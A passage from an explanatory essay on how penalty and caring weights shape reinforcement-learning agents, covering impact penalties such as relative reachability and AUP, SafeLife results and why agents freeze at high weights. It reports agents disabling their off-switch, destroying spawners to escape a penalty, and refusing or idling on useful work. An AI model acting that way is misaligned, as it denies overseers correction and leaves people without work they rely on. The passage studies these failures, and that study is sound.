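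*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) shows that the agent's policy typically changes in just one situation at each step. This is true of neighbouring policies on the hull for almost all possible rewards and environments, though hand-built grid worlds, where every move carries the same penalty, can be exceptions. One changed decision can still look like a completely new plan. If the agent turns left at the door instead of right, it enters a part of the building it never visited before, where its policy already specified an action for every square.

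As the weight on others' welfare rises from zero, the agent first leaves the selfish policy for the alternative with the lowest ratio of its own loss to others' gain. This need not be the alternative with the smallest loss or the largest gain. In Craft-World, the ratio is 1/90 for returning the key and 9/98 for letting the other go first, so the agent starts by returning the key. A favour that involves no loss to the agent has a ratio of zero, so any positive weight is enough for the agent to do it.

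The weights at which later transitions happen depend on how quickly the returns to helping diminish. In Craft-World they diminish fast. The first point the agent gives up saves the other party 90 points, and each of the next eight saves one. The two transitions are therefore a factor of 90 apart, and the agent behaves the same way across the very wide range of weights between them. Where returns diminish slowly, the transitions are close together. In the chef example, returns increase at first, because finishing the cleaning does more good per step than starting it, so the two transitions merge into one.

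The mail room also has diminishing returns. Moving the key to Room 2 adds 40% of the bystanders, and moving it on to the common area adds only another 20%. Each extra step of walking therefore raises the weight at which the agent makes the first move by 2.5, and the second by 5, on that experiment's own scale. The agent's choices at weights of 1 and 5 also imply that leaving the key in Room 2 takes only one or two more steps than leaving it in Room 1.

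After the last transition, the policy that is best for the others scores highest, and raising the weight further changes nothing. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) states this as a guarantee: if an ethical policy exists, some finite weight makes every optimal policy ethical. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a design rule of choosing the smallest weight that gives this guarantee, to interfere with the agent's task as little as possible.

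Choosing the smallest weight that maximises the ethical return makes sense when the ethical term counts violations and the agent can finish its job without committing any. It would be a mistake with a caring term that rewards all help, because at that weight the agent makes even the last sacrifice that would help others.

A designer can also use the line diagram to find transitions with fewer training runs than testing hundreds of weights would take. Li and colleagues mention an older method, *optimistic linear support*, which always trains next at the weight where a new policy could improve the score most. With two returns, that weight is a crossing point of lines already on the graph. In the simultaneous version of Craft-World, a designer could train the agent at 0 and at 10 to find the two extreme policies, whose lines cross at 0.092. Training there would reveal the policy of returning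 the key. Two more runs, at the new crossings of 1/90 and 1, would find no better policy, which would confirm both transitions. The method would take five training runs in all, though it depends on each run finding the best policy.

### When a step looks like a slope

Many published curves show behaviour changing gradually with the weight. There are two common reasons, and neither contradicts the line diagram.

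One is that the agent chooses with some randomness. A common formula makes the probability of picking one plan over another

1 / (1 + e^(−gap/T)),

where the gap is the difference between their scores and T, the *temperature*, sets how random the choice is. When the scores tie, the probability is one half. Suppose the learning agent in Craft-World chose once between its plans in this way, with T = 1. Its probability of letting the other go first, rather than second, would rise from 10% at α = 0.73 to 90% at α = 1.27. Around the first transition, the same change would take up a range 11 times narrower, because the other agent has 90 points at stake instead of 8. In general, a step stays sharper the more the others gain from it.

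If the agent instead ignores the scores a fifth of the time and acts at random, at every weight, the behaviours on either side of a transition become less distinct, but the change between them is still sudden. Q-learning doesn't smooth the transition either, even though the agent explores at random during training, because it calculates its estimates as if the agent will act as well as it can from the next step on.

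Random choice also weakens the monotonicity result. If the agent chooses among all its plans by this kind of formula, the others' expected return still can't fall as α rises, because its rate of change is the variance of W across the plans, divided by T. But the agent's own expected return can rise, because a higher α makes the agent less likely to pick plans that are bad for everyone, such as wandering about with the key.

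The other reason for a gradual curve is that it averages over situations with different transitions. For example, closing the fridge might cost the chef 1 point in each of 100 kitchens, but save the next cook 1 point in the first kitchen, 2 in the second, and so on up to 100. The chef then starts closing the fridge at a different α in each kitchen, from 1 in the first to 0.01 in the last. At α = 0.02 the chef closes it in 51 of the kitchens, at 0.1 in 91, and at 0.5 in 99. The average rises gradually, even though the chef's behaviour in each kitchen changes in a single step.

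Singh and colleagues' results look like a mixture of the two. They gave the agent a penalty of 10 points for each creature it killed and multiplied the penalty by a weight between 0.1 and 10. (This is a caring weight only if a creature loses exactly 10 points by being killed.) They estimate that one more killing earns the agent about 2.5 points in the game. If all killings were alike, the agent would carry on as before until the weight reached 0.25, and then stop. But killings per step had already fallen by almost 60% at a weight of 0.1, where each killing lost the agent only 1 point. Some killings were presumably worth less than that, for instance when the agent wasn't very hungry. Their agents also choose actions with some randomness, so the averages don't show how much each cause contributed.

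The choice of measure also matters. At the same weight of 0.1, the share of episodes with at least one killing fell only from 95% to 76%. An agent that kills once instead of four times lowers the number of killings but not the share of episodes with a killing. To find where an agent's decisions change, an experimenter has to hold the situation fixed and raise the weight.

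## What happens as the penalty for changing the world is raised?

A designer can penalise an agent for changing the world without telling it anything about what other people want, which a caring weight requires. In the best-known methods, impact is measured only by changes in the agent's own abilities, such as which situations it could still reach. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) gives the example of an AI that kicks a credit card under the fridge while crossing a room, because nobody thought to penalise kicking credit cards. A general penalty should discourage this without a list of forbidden acts.

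When the penalty weight λ is zero, the agent does whatever damage makes its task easier, and when λ is high enough, it usually stops doing the task. The values of λ at which its behaviour changes depend largely on how the penalty measures impact. The evidence is thinner than the number of papers suggests, because some papers report results only for the chosen weight, even though many were tested.

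### Relative reachability

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues proposed penalising an agent for putting states out of its own reach. At each step the agent receives

own reward − λ × average over all states s of max(R(no-op state, s) − R(actual state, s), 0).

R(x, s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s. It is 1 if the agent is already there, γⁿ if the trip takes n steps, and 0 if the agent can never get there. With γ = 1, R is 1 for every reachable state, so the penalty is λ times the share of states that the agent has put permanently out of reach.

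The worked example has two vases, each either intact or broken, so there are four possible states. Breaking one vase puts two of the four states out of reach, which gives a penalty of λ/2. Breaking the other puts one more out of reach and raises the total penalty to 3λ/4. Each further vase would add half as much as the one before, so the total stays below λ however many vases the agent breaks.

This affects the weight at which the agent's behaviour changes. Suppose that walking around each vase takes one extra step, which loses the agent 1 point, and that the agent incurs each penalty once. With one vase in the way, the agent spares it at any λ above 2. With two, it breaks both until λ reaches 8/3 and then spares both, and no weight makes it spare exactly one. With a hundred, it breaks them all until λ is about 100. The penalty grows with the damage, as Krakovna and colleagues intended, but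 it takes a much higher weight to make the agent spare the vases when there are many of them.

The method was tested on small grid worlds in which the main task was worth 50 points. Eight weights from 0.1 to 300 were tried for each world and each version of the penalty, but results were reported only for the weight that scored best on a hidden measure of both success and safety. A success therefore shows that at least one weight worked, but not how wide the useful range was. A complete failure is more informative, because it means that none of the eight weights worked.

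One failure came from a simpler penalty, which measures only how hard it would be to get back to the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. In one world, the agent has to move a box to reach its goal, and it can't fully undo the move whichever way it pushes. The simpler penalty is at its maximum either way, so the agent took the shortest route and wedged the box in a corner.

The other failure involved a bystander, a hungry person waiting to eat a dish of sushi at the end of a conveyor belt. When Krakovna and colleagues measured relative reachability against the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because once the person ate it, no state containing the sushi could be reached. Taking the sushi added no steps to the agent's route to its goal, so even a tiny weight on the penalty was enough to make it interfere. Measuring against the no-op state removed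 the problem, since the person would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

### Rewarding the agent for what it could do next

Two years later, Krakovna and colleagues replaced the penalty with a bonus for being able to do another task afterwards. Each possible next task consists of reaching one particular state, and is worth γⁿ if the agent could get there in n steps. When the agent finishes its current task, it receives

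λ × average over possible next tasks of min(value from the actual state, value from the no-op state).

The agent also receives a small part of this bonus at every earlier step. Taking the smaller of the two values removes any reason to rescue the sushi, since the agent gets no credit for keeping options that would have disappeared anyway. In worlds without chance, this version gives the same incentives as the relative reachability penalty.

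These results also cover only one weight per experiment, but the researchers chose it differently. They tried eight weights between 0.3 and 1,000 and took the highest that still let the agent earn its full task reward, or 90% of it when a neural network estimated the bonus. A designer can follow this rule without knowing what the side effects might be. The chosen weight is below the point where the agent starts to neglect its task, but it could be lower by a factor of up to about three, because that is the gap between neighbouring weights.

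Without the bonus, the agent broke the vase in one world, cornered the box in another, and trapped two or three boxes per episode in two coin-collecting puzzles. It did none of this with the exact bonus in the three worlds where the researchers could calculate that bonus. With the estimated bonus, it caused an average of 0.12 side effects per episode in the vase world, 0.22 in the box world, and 0.53 and 1.04 in the two puzzles. The agent took the sushi in every episode when the bonus ignored the no-op state, but never when the exact bonus included that state.

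### Attainable utility preservation

*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. Turner and colleagues defined the reward for taking action a in 2019 as

own reward − λ × (Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(no-op)|) / (Σ Qᵢ(no-op)).

Qᵢ(a) is the return the agent could get on auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as it could. The auxiliary goals are arbitrary. In the experiments, each one assigned every state a random number between 0 and 1. As Turner explains, the hope is that an agent that stays able to pursue random goals also stays able to pursue the right one.

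The formula counts gains in ability as well as losses to discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, disabling the switch makes the agent more able to pursue nearly every goal, so a penalty for losses alone would not deter it.

Turner and colleagues built five grid worlds, each with one side effect to avoid. In four of them the agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal square, and in the fifth for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. Episodes lasted at most 20 steps, and the agent trained for 6,000 of them, using 30 random auxiliary goals and a default λ of 0.67. A hidden score deducted 2 points for the side effect, and the performance curves average this score over 50 trials.

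| World | Side effect | No penalty | AUP, learned by trial and error | AUP, planning nine steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushes a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Damage | Bumps into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Correction | Disables its off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Offset | Saves a vase, then puts it back on the belt | Passes | Passes | Passes |
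| Interference | Stops a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Turner and colleagues then varied λ for the agent that learned by trial and error. In the Options world, the agent went back to pushing the crate into the corner when λ was small. Above λ = 1, it never ended an episode by reaching the goal. They suggested starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent works, since that is less likely to produce a reckless agent than starting low. They also varied the number of auxiliary goals and found that five were enough.

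The useful range is different in the Correction world, where the learning agent leaves its off-switch alone only when λ is above 1. Shutdown takes two steps, but the penalty is measured just one step ahead, when the agent could still disable the switch. For an auxiliary goal of staying switched on, with γ = 0.996, disabling the switch is therefore measured as a change of 1 point instead of the true 250. This penalty is too small to deter it, so the agent leaves the switch alone only once it has no use for the goal behind it. No single weight gives this agent the best outcome in all five worlds. Planning nine steps ahead solves the problem at the ordinary weight of 0.67.

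### Why the limit is exactly 1

The limit at λ = 1 follows from the division in the formula. Entering the goal square ends the episode. After that, the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal, so Qᵢ(enter) is 0 for every i, and the numerator becomes

Σ |0 − Qᵢ(no-op)| = Σ Qᵢ(no-op).

This equals the denominator, so the ratio is 1 whichever random goals the agent has. Entering the goal square therefore brings a reward of 1 − λ, while doing nothing brings 0. When λ is above 1, the agent does better by staying out.

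In practice the agent may stop at a slightly lower λ, because walking to the goal also changes its abilities a little. If the walk adds penalties of 0.05λ, the agent stops at λ = 1/1.05, or about 0.95.

Without the division, the limit would be 1 divided by the total return the agent could get on its 30 auxiliary goals. At a discount of 0.996, each goal could be worth up to 250, so the total could be as high as 7,500 and the limit as low as 0.00013. The limit would also change with every new draw of random goals. The division removes this dependence, but the limit still scales with the task reward, so the agent would stop at λ = 10 if the task were worth 10 points.

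The limit also depends on the choice to count the end of an episode as the loss of every ability. Under the future-task bonus, the next task instead starts from wherever the current one ends, so an agent that finishes keeps its bonus. It has a reason to neglect the task only if the task itself uses something up. For example, collecting a coin makes the coin disappear, which rules out any later task that needs it.

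A similar calculation gives the lower end of AUP's useful range. The agent avoids a side effect once λ exceeds the reward it loses by being careful, divided by the extra share of its abilities that the side effect would change. Suppose the safe route takes two more steps, which lowers the value of the goal by about 0.008 at this discount. If pushing the crate into the corner changes the agent's abilities by 2 percentage points more than the safe route does, the agent takes the safe route when λ is above 0.4. If the difference is only 0.5 points, λ must exceed 1.6, and the agent stops reaching the goal before λ gets that high.

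### A sweep in a larger world

SafeLife is a set of larger grid worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced it and includes a full table of results for each penalty weight. The agent earns 3 points for each living cell it creates in a marked area, or 1 point for each red cell it removes, plus 1 point for reaching the exit. Fragile green patterns surround the places where it works, but its reward does not depend on them.

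The penalty was much simpler than AUP. The agent lost λ points for every cell that differed from its starting state, apart from its own cell and its goals, and got the points back if it restored the cell. Wainwright and Eckersley measured damage to the green patterns by comparing the end of each episode with what would have happened without the agent. A damage score of 0 means no disturbance, and 1 is the maximum. They cut off any episode that reached 1,000 steps.

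| λ | Creation: task done | Steps | Damage | Removal: task done | Steps | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 499 | 0.35 | 76% | 69 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 569 | 0.33 | 70% | 87 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 42% | 773 | 0.21 | 70% | 153 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 26% | 980 | 0.13 | 49% | 566 | 0.12 |
| 2.0 | 27% | 978 | 0.13 | 53% | 562 | 0.10 |

Wainwright and Eckersley judged λ = 1 a good compromise, though still not very safe. As λ rises from 1 to 1.5, the agent's work slows sharply. The exit opens only after the agent has done half the task, so an agent too cautious to get that far stays in the level until time runs out, and it still does some damage. No penalty in this sweep let the agent finish the task without harm, so by that standard the sweep has no useful range.

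The figures for each weight come from a single trained agent, tested ten times on each of 100 levels. Small reversals, such as the rise from 49% to 53% at the bottom of the table, may only reflect luck in training, but the broad trend is much larger than these reversals.

The penalty worked far worse in levels with *spawners*, which keep producing new yellow cells at random. These are the results for the removal task:

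| λ | Task done | Steps | Damage to green | Damage to yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 29% | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 1% | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Chance alone produces a yellow score of about 0.1. At λ = 0.5, the agent still does most of its task, but it takes more than seven times as long and almost wipes out the yellow patterns. Each new yellow cell differs from the starting state, so the agent avoids the penalty by destroying the spawners that make them. By λ = 1.5, it does almost nothing. As the weight rises, the agent goes from careless to destructive to inactive. The destructive stage has the same cause as the agent's interest in the sushi, since both penalties compare the world with its starting state.

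In a third kind of level, the agent only has to reach the exit through moving patterns. Raising the penalty weight to 0.1 cut its success rate from 64% to 6.7%, and raising it to 0.2 cut it to 3.4%, with no reduction in damage. Reaching the exit earns 1 point, so at a weight of 0.1 the penalty for ten cells out of place cancels that reward, and in these levels cells change constantly without the agent. The weight that looked best for creating and removing patterns was at least ten times too high for these levels.

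### AUP in the same world

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to SafeLife. SafeLife's worlds are too large to use 30 random goals defined over every state, so the researchers trained a small network to compress what the agent sees into a single number, which they used as the only auxiliary reward. They raised λ gradually from 0.001 to 0.1 during training. They chose their settings on the first task below and kept them for the other three. They compared the AUP agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

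| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Damage, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Creation, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Removal | Similar | About 75% |
| Creation, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Creation with spawners | 111% | 39% |

These results all used a final weight of 0.1. In another set of runs on the first task, the same settings gave 98% of the reward and just over half the damage, so the size of the benefit varies between sets of runs.

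Turner and colleagues tried higher final weights only on the first task, testing 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5. The agent became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving altogether at 1 and 5. The similarity to the earlier limit at λ = 1 is a coincidence, because the SafeLife formula omits the division that fixed that limit, so its weights have a different scale.

The agent may also stop because it doesn't have time to adapt its policy during training. Turner and colleagues explain that this happens when the penalty is too severe, and the agent chooses the no-op to escape it. In that case, a careful policy with a higher return might exist at the same λ, and the agent might find it if λ were increased more slowly.

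The best policy's task return can't rise as λ rises, but these agents only learn a fairly good policy, so their reward can rise with the penalty, as it did in two of the tasks. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide the agent's learning, since the agent with the penalty also learned faster.

### Weights that change while the agent works

Studies from 2026 have mostly looked for ways around choosing a fixed λ. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP so that λ rises after each harmful action and falls after each harmless one, until the rate of harm settles near a target. Their penalty adds up how differently several overseers score an action and a cautious reference action, and it doesn't divide by anything. They prove that the agent always takes the reference action once λ reaches the largest value, over all situations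 and actions, of

(extra reward from the action) / (penalty for the action).

AUP's limit at 1 is a special case in which entering the goal earns 1 extra point and has a penalty of 1. The proof assumes that every alternative to the reference action has some penalty. If a useful action has no penalty, no weight will stop the agent from taking it.

To compare directly with AUP, Overman and Bayati used a 10-by-12 grid where animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. The agent has to cross the grid without harming them, and its reference action is to stay put. In a 70-step summer run, an agent with a fixed λ of 0.2 did more harm than one with a varying weight (88 against 61) and stood still for longer (up to 24 steps in a row against 14). In winter the fixed-weight agent did less harm (19 against 55), but it waited for up to 33 steps and visited only 19 squares against 36. In longer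 runs at almost the same rate of harm, the varying-weight agent earned a total reward of 70 and the fixed-weight agent 62. This fairly demonstrates that one weight can be too low in some conditions and too high in others, although Overman and Bayati designed the seasons to bring out that difference.

They also tested the method on *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text adventure in which a language model chooses between about five actions at a time. With no penalty, the model earned 54 points and committed ethical violations at a rate of 21.5%. With a target rate of 15%, λ peaked at 0.49 on average, and the model earned 55.5 points with a violation rate of 12.7%. With a target rate of 5%, λ peaked at 0.82, and the model earned 39.5 points with a violation rate of 6.2%. A model that always took the reference action, as an agent with a very high λ would, still earned 35 points, because the game has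 no way to do nothing and the reference was the least harmful action available.

Doing nothing isn't always safe either. Wainwright and Eckersley point out that a driver who compares their actions at each moment with doing nothing might conclude that letting go of the steering wheel is the least disruptive choice. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that the side-effects literature uses its reference to measure impact, not to judge how well an agent performs.

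*RLVP* (2026) tests a penalty with no task reward, an extreme that a rising λ approaches but never reaches. Task success fell to zero in every training run. The paper recommends keeping the task reward as the main signal and rewarding the agent for complying with a rule as well as penalising it for breaking one.

### Protecting people without representing them

In the Damage world, AUP protects a person even though the agent's objective doesn't refer to people. If the agent bumps into the person, the person disappears from the grid, and the agent can no longer reach any state that includes the person. Many random goals assign value to those states, so the agent's abilities change and it incurs a penalty. It avoids the person for the same reason it avoids wedging the crate in a corner.

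A caring weight, α, would be useful over a much wider range in that world. Suppose the agent's caring term counted the 2 points that the hidden score deducts for a collision, and that letting the person pass took two steps. The delay would lower the value of the goal by about 0.008, so the agent would wait at any α above 0.004. It would also keep reaching the goal however high α was, because a safe arrival doesn't harm the person. The AUP agent stops reaching the goal at λ = 1, whether or not anyone is in danger.

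Unlike the caring agent, the AUP agent doesn't need to know that collisions harm people, but it misses harms that leave its own abilities intact. A robot that vacuums at three in the morning wakes the household, but its penalty is tiny because waking people hardly changes what it can do. For the same reason, the agent in the shared kitchen that considered only its own future tasks overlooked the next cook's allergy. Raising λ enough to prevent such harms would also increase the penalty for every useful action that changes the agent's abilities.

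Some recent penalties measure harm to the people affected instead. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a weight times the rate at which an action harms people compared with a reference action. In one of its examples, surgery on patients with early-stage disease may cause complications that a less invasive treatment would have avoided. This weight is closer to a caring weight that counts only losses, but it still can't be converted to α because a rate of harm doesn't show how much each person loses.

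*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) applies a penalty for harming others to agents built on language models. These agents do favours for one another that sometimes damage the work of an absent team. Among favours designed to tempt the agents into causing such damage, the penalty cut the share that harmed the team from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also granted fewer favours overall, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, and the success rate of the agents requesting them fell by seven points too. The paper compares one penalty with none, so the results don't show whether a larger penalty would prevent the remaining harm or mainly make the agents refuse more requests.

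## Why do agents freeze or never finish at high weights?

A high weight can stop an agent from completing its task in two ways. Under an impact penalty, the agent avoids the whole penalty by doing nothing, so it freezes once the penalty on every useful act outweighs the reward. A caring agent can keep moving but never finish if its objective counts other people's losses only when the task ends, because not finishing keeps those losses from being counted.

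### The weight at which doing nothing wins

Suppose a plan earns a total reward r and has a total penalty p before the weight multiplies it. Its score is

r − λp.

The no-op earns nothing, and comparing each action with doing nothing gives it no penalty, as Tong and colleagues note. It therefore scores 0 at every λ, and a plan beats it only while λ is below r/p. The agent freezes when λ exceeds

the largest value of r/p among the available plans.

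This inaction threshold is Overman and Bayati's ratio, applied to whole plans instead of single actions. The agent gives up last on the plan with the most reward per unit of penalty, though that plan may earn little. For example, it keeps doing a chore that earns 1 point with a penalty of 0.01 until λ = 100, long after it has abandoned a job that earns 10 points with a penalty of 5.

### When the agent ever chooses the careful plan

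A designer wants more than an agent that keeps moving. There should be some weight at which it does the job carefully. Suppose a robot carries boxes through a room full of vases. The reckless route earns R with a penalty of P, and a careful route earns less, r, with a smaller penalty, p. The careful route beats the reckless one when λ is above

(R − r) / (P − p)

and it beats doing nothing when λ is below r/p. A useful range exists only if the first number is smaller than the second, which simplifies to

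r/p > R/P.

The careful plan must earn more reward per unit of penalty than the reckless one. In the table, the reckless plan always earns 10 points with a penalty of 5, or 2 points per unit of penalty, and only the careful plan's figures vary.

| Careful route (reward, penalty) | Reward per unit of penalty | Beats reckless above | Beats doing nothing below | Useful range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 1) | 8 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.5 to 8 |
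| (5, 2.4) | 2.08 | 1.92 | 2.08 | 1.92 to 2.08 |
| (4, 3) | 1.33 | 3 | 1.33 | None |

With the careful route in the bottom row, the robot takes the reckless route until λ = 2 and then stops working. At λ = 2, the careful route scores −2, while the reckless route and stopping work both score 0.

This is the same kind of gap as in the kitchen, where no weight led the chef to clear only the counters.

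We can apply the condition to measured results. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots on eight standard safety tasks with 25 fixed penalty weights between 0.1 and 10. For each task, they picked the best weight for a loose and a strict limit on safety violations, which they call costs. (Their weights multiply these costs, not anyone's return, so they don't convert to α.) These are the averages for the four navigation tasks, over ten training runs each:

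| Task | Loose limit (25): return, cost | Return per unit of cost | Strict limit (10): return, cost | Return per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 45.2, 4.8 | 9.5 | 43.4, 3.9 | 11.1 |
| Goal | 23.8, 25.5 | 0.93 | 5.8, 8.5 | 0.68 |
| Push | 5.0, 28.1 | 0.18 | 0.9, 11.9 | 0.07 |
| Button | 3.8, 14.1 | 0.27 | 0.3, 11.4 | 0.02 |

In Circle, the more careful robot gets more return per unit of cost, so careful behaviour is easy to obtain. In the other three tasks, it gets less return per unit of cost. If standing still brings no return and no cost in those tasks, a robot that always found the best policy would stand still rather than settle on the careful behaviour in the right-hand columns. The trained robots did show that careful behaviour on average, perhaps because training fell short of the best policy or because the average mixes busy runs with idle ones. Results varied widely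 between runs, so the ratios are rough.

### Turning the dial down from the top

Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent works. Armstrong and Levinstein had already considered this procedure and doubted that it was safe. Nobody knows the right weight in advance, so a designer can't know how large each reduction should be. The AI might do nothing through a million reductions, and the next one might skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one.

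The middle row of the first table shows how easily this can happen. A designer who starts with λ at 10 and keeps halving it tests 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25. The robot is idle at 2.5 and reckless at 1.25, so the designer never learns that a careful route exists. Lindner and colleagues point out that the same failure can occur with any fixed step size and with the other common ways of tuning such a setting.

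Smaller steps help if there is a range to find. In that row, each weight has to be within about 8% of the last, so getting down from 10 takes about 20 training runs. A shortcut is to train the robot once in simulation with no penalty, measure R and P for the reckless route, and then train it again at λ = R/P. At that weight the reckless route and the no-op both score 0, so a careful plan wins if and only if it has a higher ratio of R to P. Here the second run is at λ = 2, where the careful route scores 0.2. That margin is small enough to miss easily if training is noisy, and no search will help with the bottom row.

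Armstrong and Levinstein's deeper objection is that a safe range may not exist for a powerful AI. If people can tell that the AI did anything, the news might spread and influence economic policy or the future of AI development. Every useful act would then have a large impact, which the AI could avoid only by doing nothing.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that a designer may not recognise when the weight has reached the safe range. The agent may foresee long-term effects of its actions that people don't, so a weight can look safe when it isn't.

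### Jumps in trained agents

Experiments with simulated robots show similar jumps. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam and colleagues (2017) rewarded a four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a safe zone narrower than the circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot ran up huge penalties, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. A useful range may lie between these two weights, where they ran no tests, but it can't span more than a factor of five. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019), agents that had to move at a target speed tended to stand still when a fixed penalty weight was too high and to overshoot the target when it was too low.

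Agents can also freeze below the inaction threshold if the penalty is too severe early in training, as Turner and colleagues explained for SafeLife. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) gives a similar warning, and the ratio r/p explains why. Suppose a beginner bumps into so many things that it earns 1 point but incurs a penalty of 2. It does better standing still once λ exceeds 0.5, although the careful route it hasn't discovered would be worth taking up to λ = 8.

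Lowering the weight during training is difficult because the agent's abilities are changing at the same time. When Achiam and colleagues started an automatically adjusted weight at 1,000 for a simpler robot, the robot stayed within its safety limit but earned much less. They argue that starting high isn't generally enough, because once the weight has fallen, the agent may learn something that requires a higher one. The four-legged robot, whose adjustable weight started at zero, stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, after about 350 rounds of training. Its unsafe behaviour then increased faster than the weight could. In the terms used above, R had risen, which raised the lower end of the useful range.

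### Why useful acts carry so much penalty

Lindner and colleagues describe environments so sensitive that almost any action changes the future. A robot that walks across a yard disturbs the air, and weeks later the weather is different. The penalty then applies to ordinary actions such as moving, which nearly every task requires.

Suppose that being active adds c to the penalty of both routes in the top row of the first table. The careful route still beats the reckless one above λ = 0.5, because the gap between their penalties hasn't changed, but it now beats doing nothing only below λ = 8/(1 + c). The useful range shrinks to between 0.5 and 1 at c = 7, and disappears at c = 15.

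A more capable agent has a larger c because it predicts more of the consequences of its actions. Making the agent worse at prediction would be a poor remedy because, as Lindner and colleagues note, an agent has to predict side effects to avoid them.

Some penalties also exaggerate the impact of any action that needs a follow-up. To catch delayed effects, they are based on a simulation in which the agent takes one action and then does nothing more. Lindner and colleagues observe that a robot in this simulation can jump but can't prepare to land, so the penalty for jumping includes a fall that would never happen.

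Their example of a chemical plant shows a different problem, in which the less harmful plan gets the larger penalty. An AI earns reward for production, and its penalty is the mass of waste the plant releases. Suppose one reaction earns 10 points and releases 2 tonnes of mostly toxic waste, and another earns 10 points and releases 4 tonnes of oxygen. The AI runs the toxic reaction at every λ between 0 and 5 and shuts the plant down above that, so it never runs the harmless one. The condition for a useful range compares reward with *measured* impact, which in this case has little to do with harm.

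### Widening the range

Armstrong and Levinstein recommend capping the task reward at a level the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty, and leaving the penalty uncapped. Suppose the cap is 10 points, a careful plan earns 8 with a penalty of 1, and every dangerous plan has a penalty of at least 10. A dangerous plan then earns at most 2 more points than the careful plan and has at least 9 more units of penalty, so it can beat the careful plan only when λ is below 2/9, or about 0.22. The careful plan beats doing nothing up to λ = 8. The safe range spans a factor of 36, so a designer who halves λ each time can't skip over it. This all depends on the penalty measure reliably giving dangerous plans a large penalty.

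They also suggest leaving the intended effect out of the penalty. For example, the penalty could cover everything except the contents of one message the AI sends. The useful plan then avoids much of the penalty, but this doesn't make the message any safer.

In their more elaborate example, two AIs each supply one of the two coordinates for aiming a laser that has to deflect an asteroid. Each AI is penalised only for the impact it would have if the other were switched off, and in that case the laser would miss anyway. Supplying the right coordinate therefore has almost no measured impact, but the two coordinates together save the Earth. The scheme fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other at work.

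For sensitive environments, Lindner and colleagues favour comparing probabilities instead of two exact courses of events, an idea they credit to Armstrong and Levinstein. The robot in the yard may change which day it rains next month, but it hardly changes the chance of rain, so c would be small. In 2021, they knew of no working method based on this idea. They also suggest treating a high penalty as a signal to ask the designer, so in some cases the agent would ask a question instead of freezing.

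They also propose testing each choice of penalty and weight in a series of environments that increasingly resemble the real one. A trading system, for instance, could run on historical prices and then on deliberately extreme ones. This is probably the most practical suggestion, but a weight that works in one environment will work in the next only if the ratios of reward to penalty stay the same. In SafeLife, the weight that suited one kind of level was at least ten times too high for another.

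A designer can also set a limit on harm and let an algorithm find the weight. Spoor and colleagues compared two common update rules with the best fixed weights and found that none of the three was best everywhere. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, keep adjusting the weight after training. It starts at zero, rises after an episode that exceeds the harm limit, falls after one that stays under it, and can't exceed a ceiling that the researchers set beforehand on training tasks. In all five simulated environments, the agent caused less harm on average than one without the adjustment, though it earned less reward in four of them. Because the weight starts at zero, the agent has to exceed the limit before it becomes more careful, so the method suits harms that people can tolerate a few times.

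The shape of the penalty also matters. *CSPO* (2026) notes that if the penalty grows with the square of the amount by which the agent exceeds its limit, the agent generally keeps exactly to the limit only as the weight goes to infinity. Squaring makes the penalty for a tiny excess very small, so at any finite weight the agent can still gain more from a small breach than it loses.

### When doing nothing does harm

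Wainwright and Eckersley use the example of a driver who lets go of the steering wheel. Naiff and Goel use a similar example, a self-driving car that crashes if it does nothing as it enters a bend.

The formula ignores the crash and also penalises the agent for preventing it. The no-op scores 0 whatever it leads to, so the crash has no penalty. Steering round the bend incurs a penalty for how much the outcome differs from the crash. If steering earns 10 points and the difference measures 5, steering scores below 0 at any λ above 2, so the system does nothing and the car leaves the road.

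Comparing with inaction from the start doesn't solve the problem if the system takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing the no-op with a policy that experts know to be safe, which for a car might mean slowing down and pulling over. But designing such a policy takes time and isn't always feasible, and they regard the problem as open for any task that needs continuous control. Robots that stop in crowds and language models that refuse requests also raise the question of whether doing nothing is safe, since people may be relying on them to act.

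### Why caring leads to sacrifice instead

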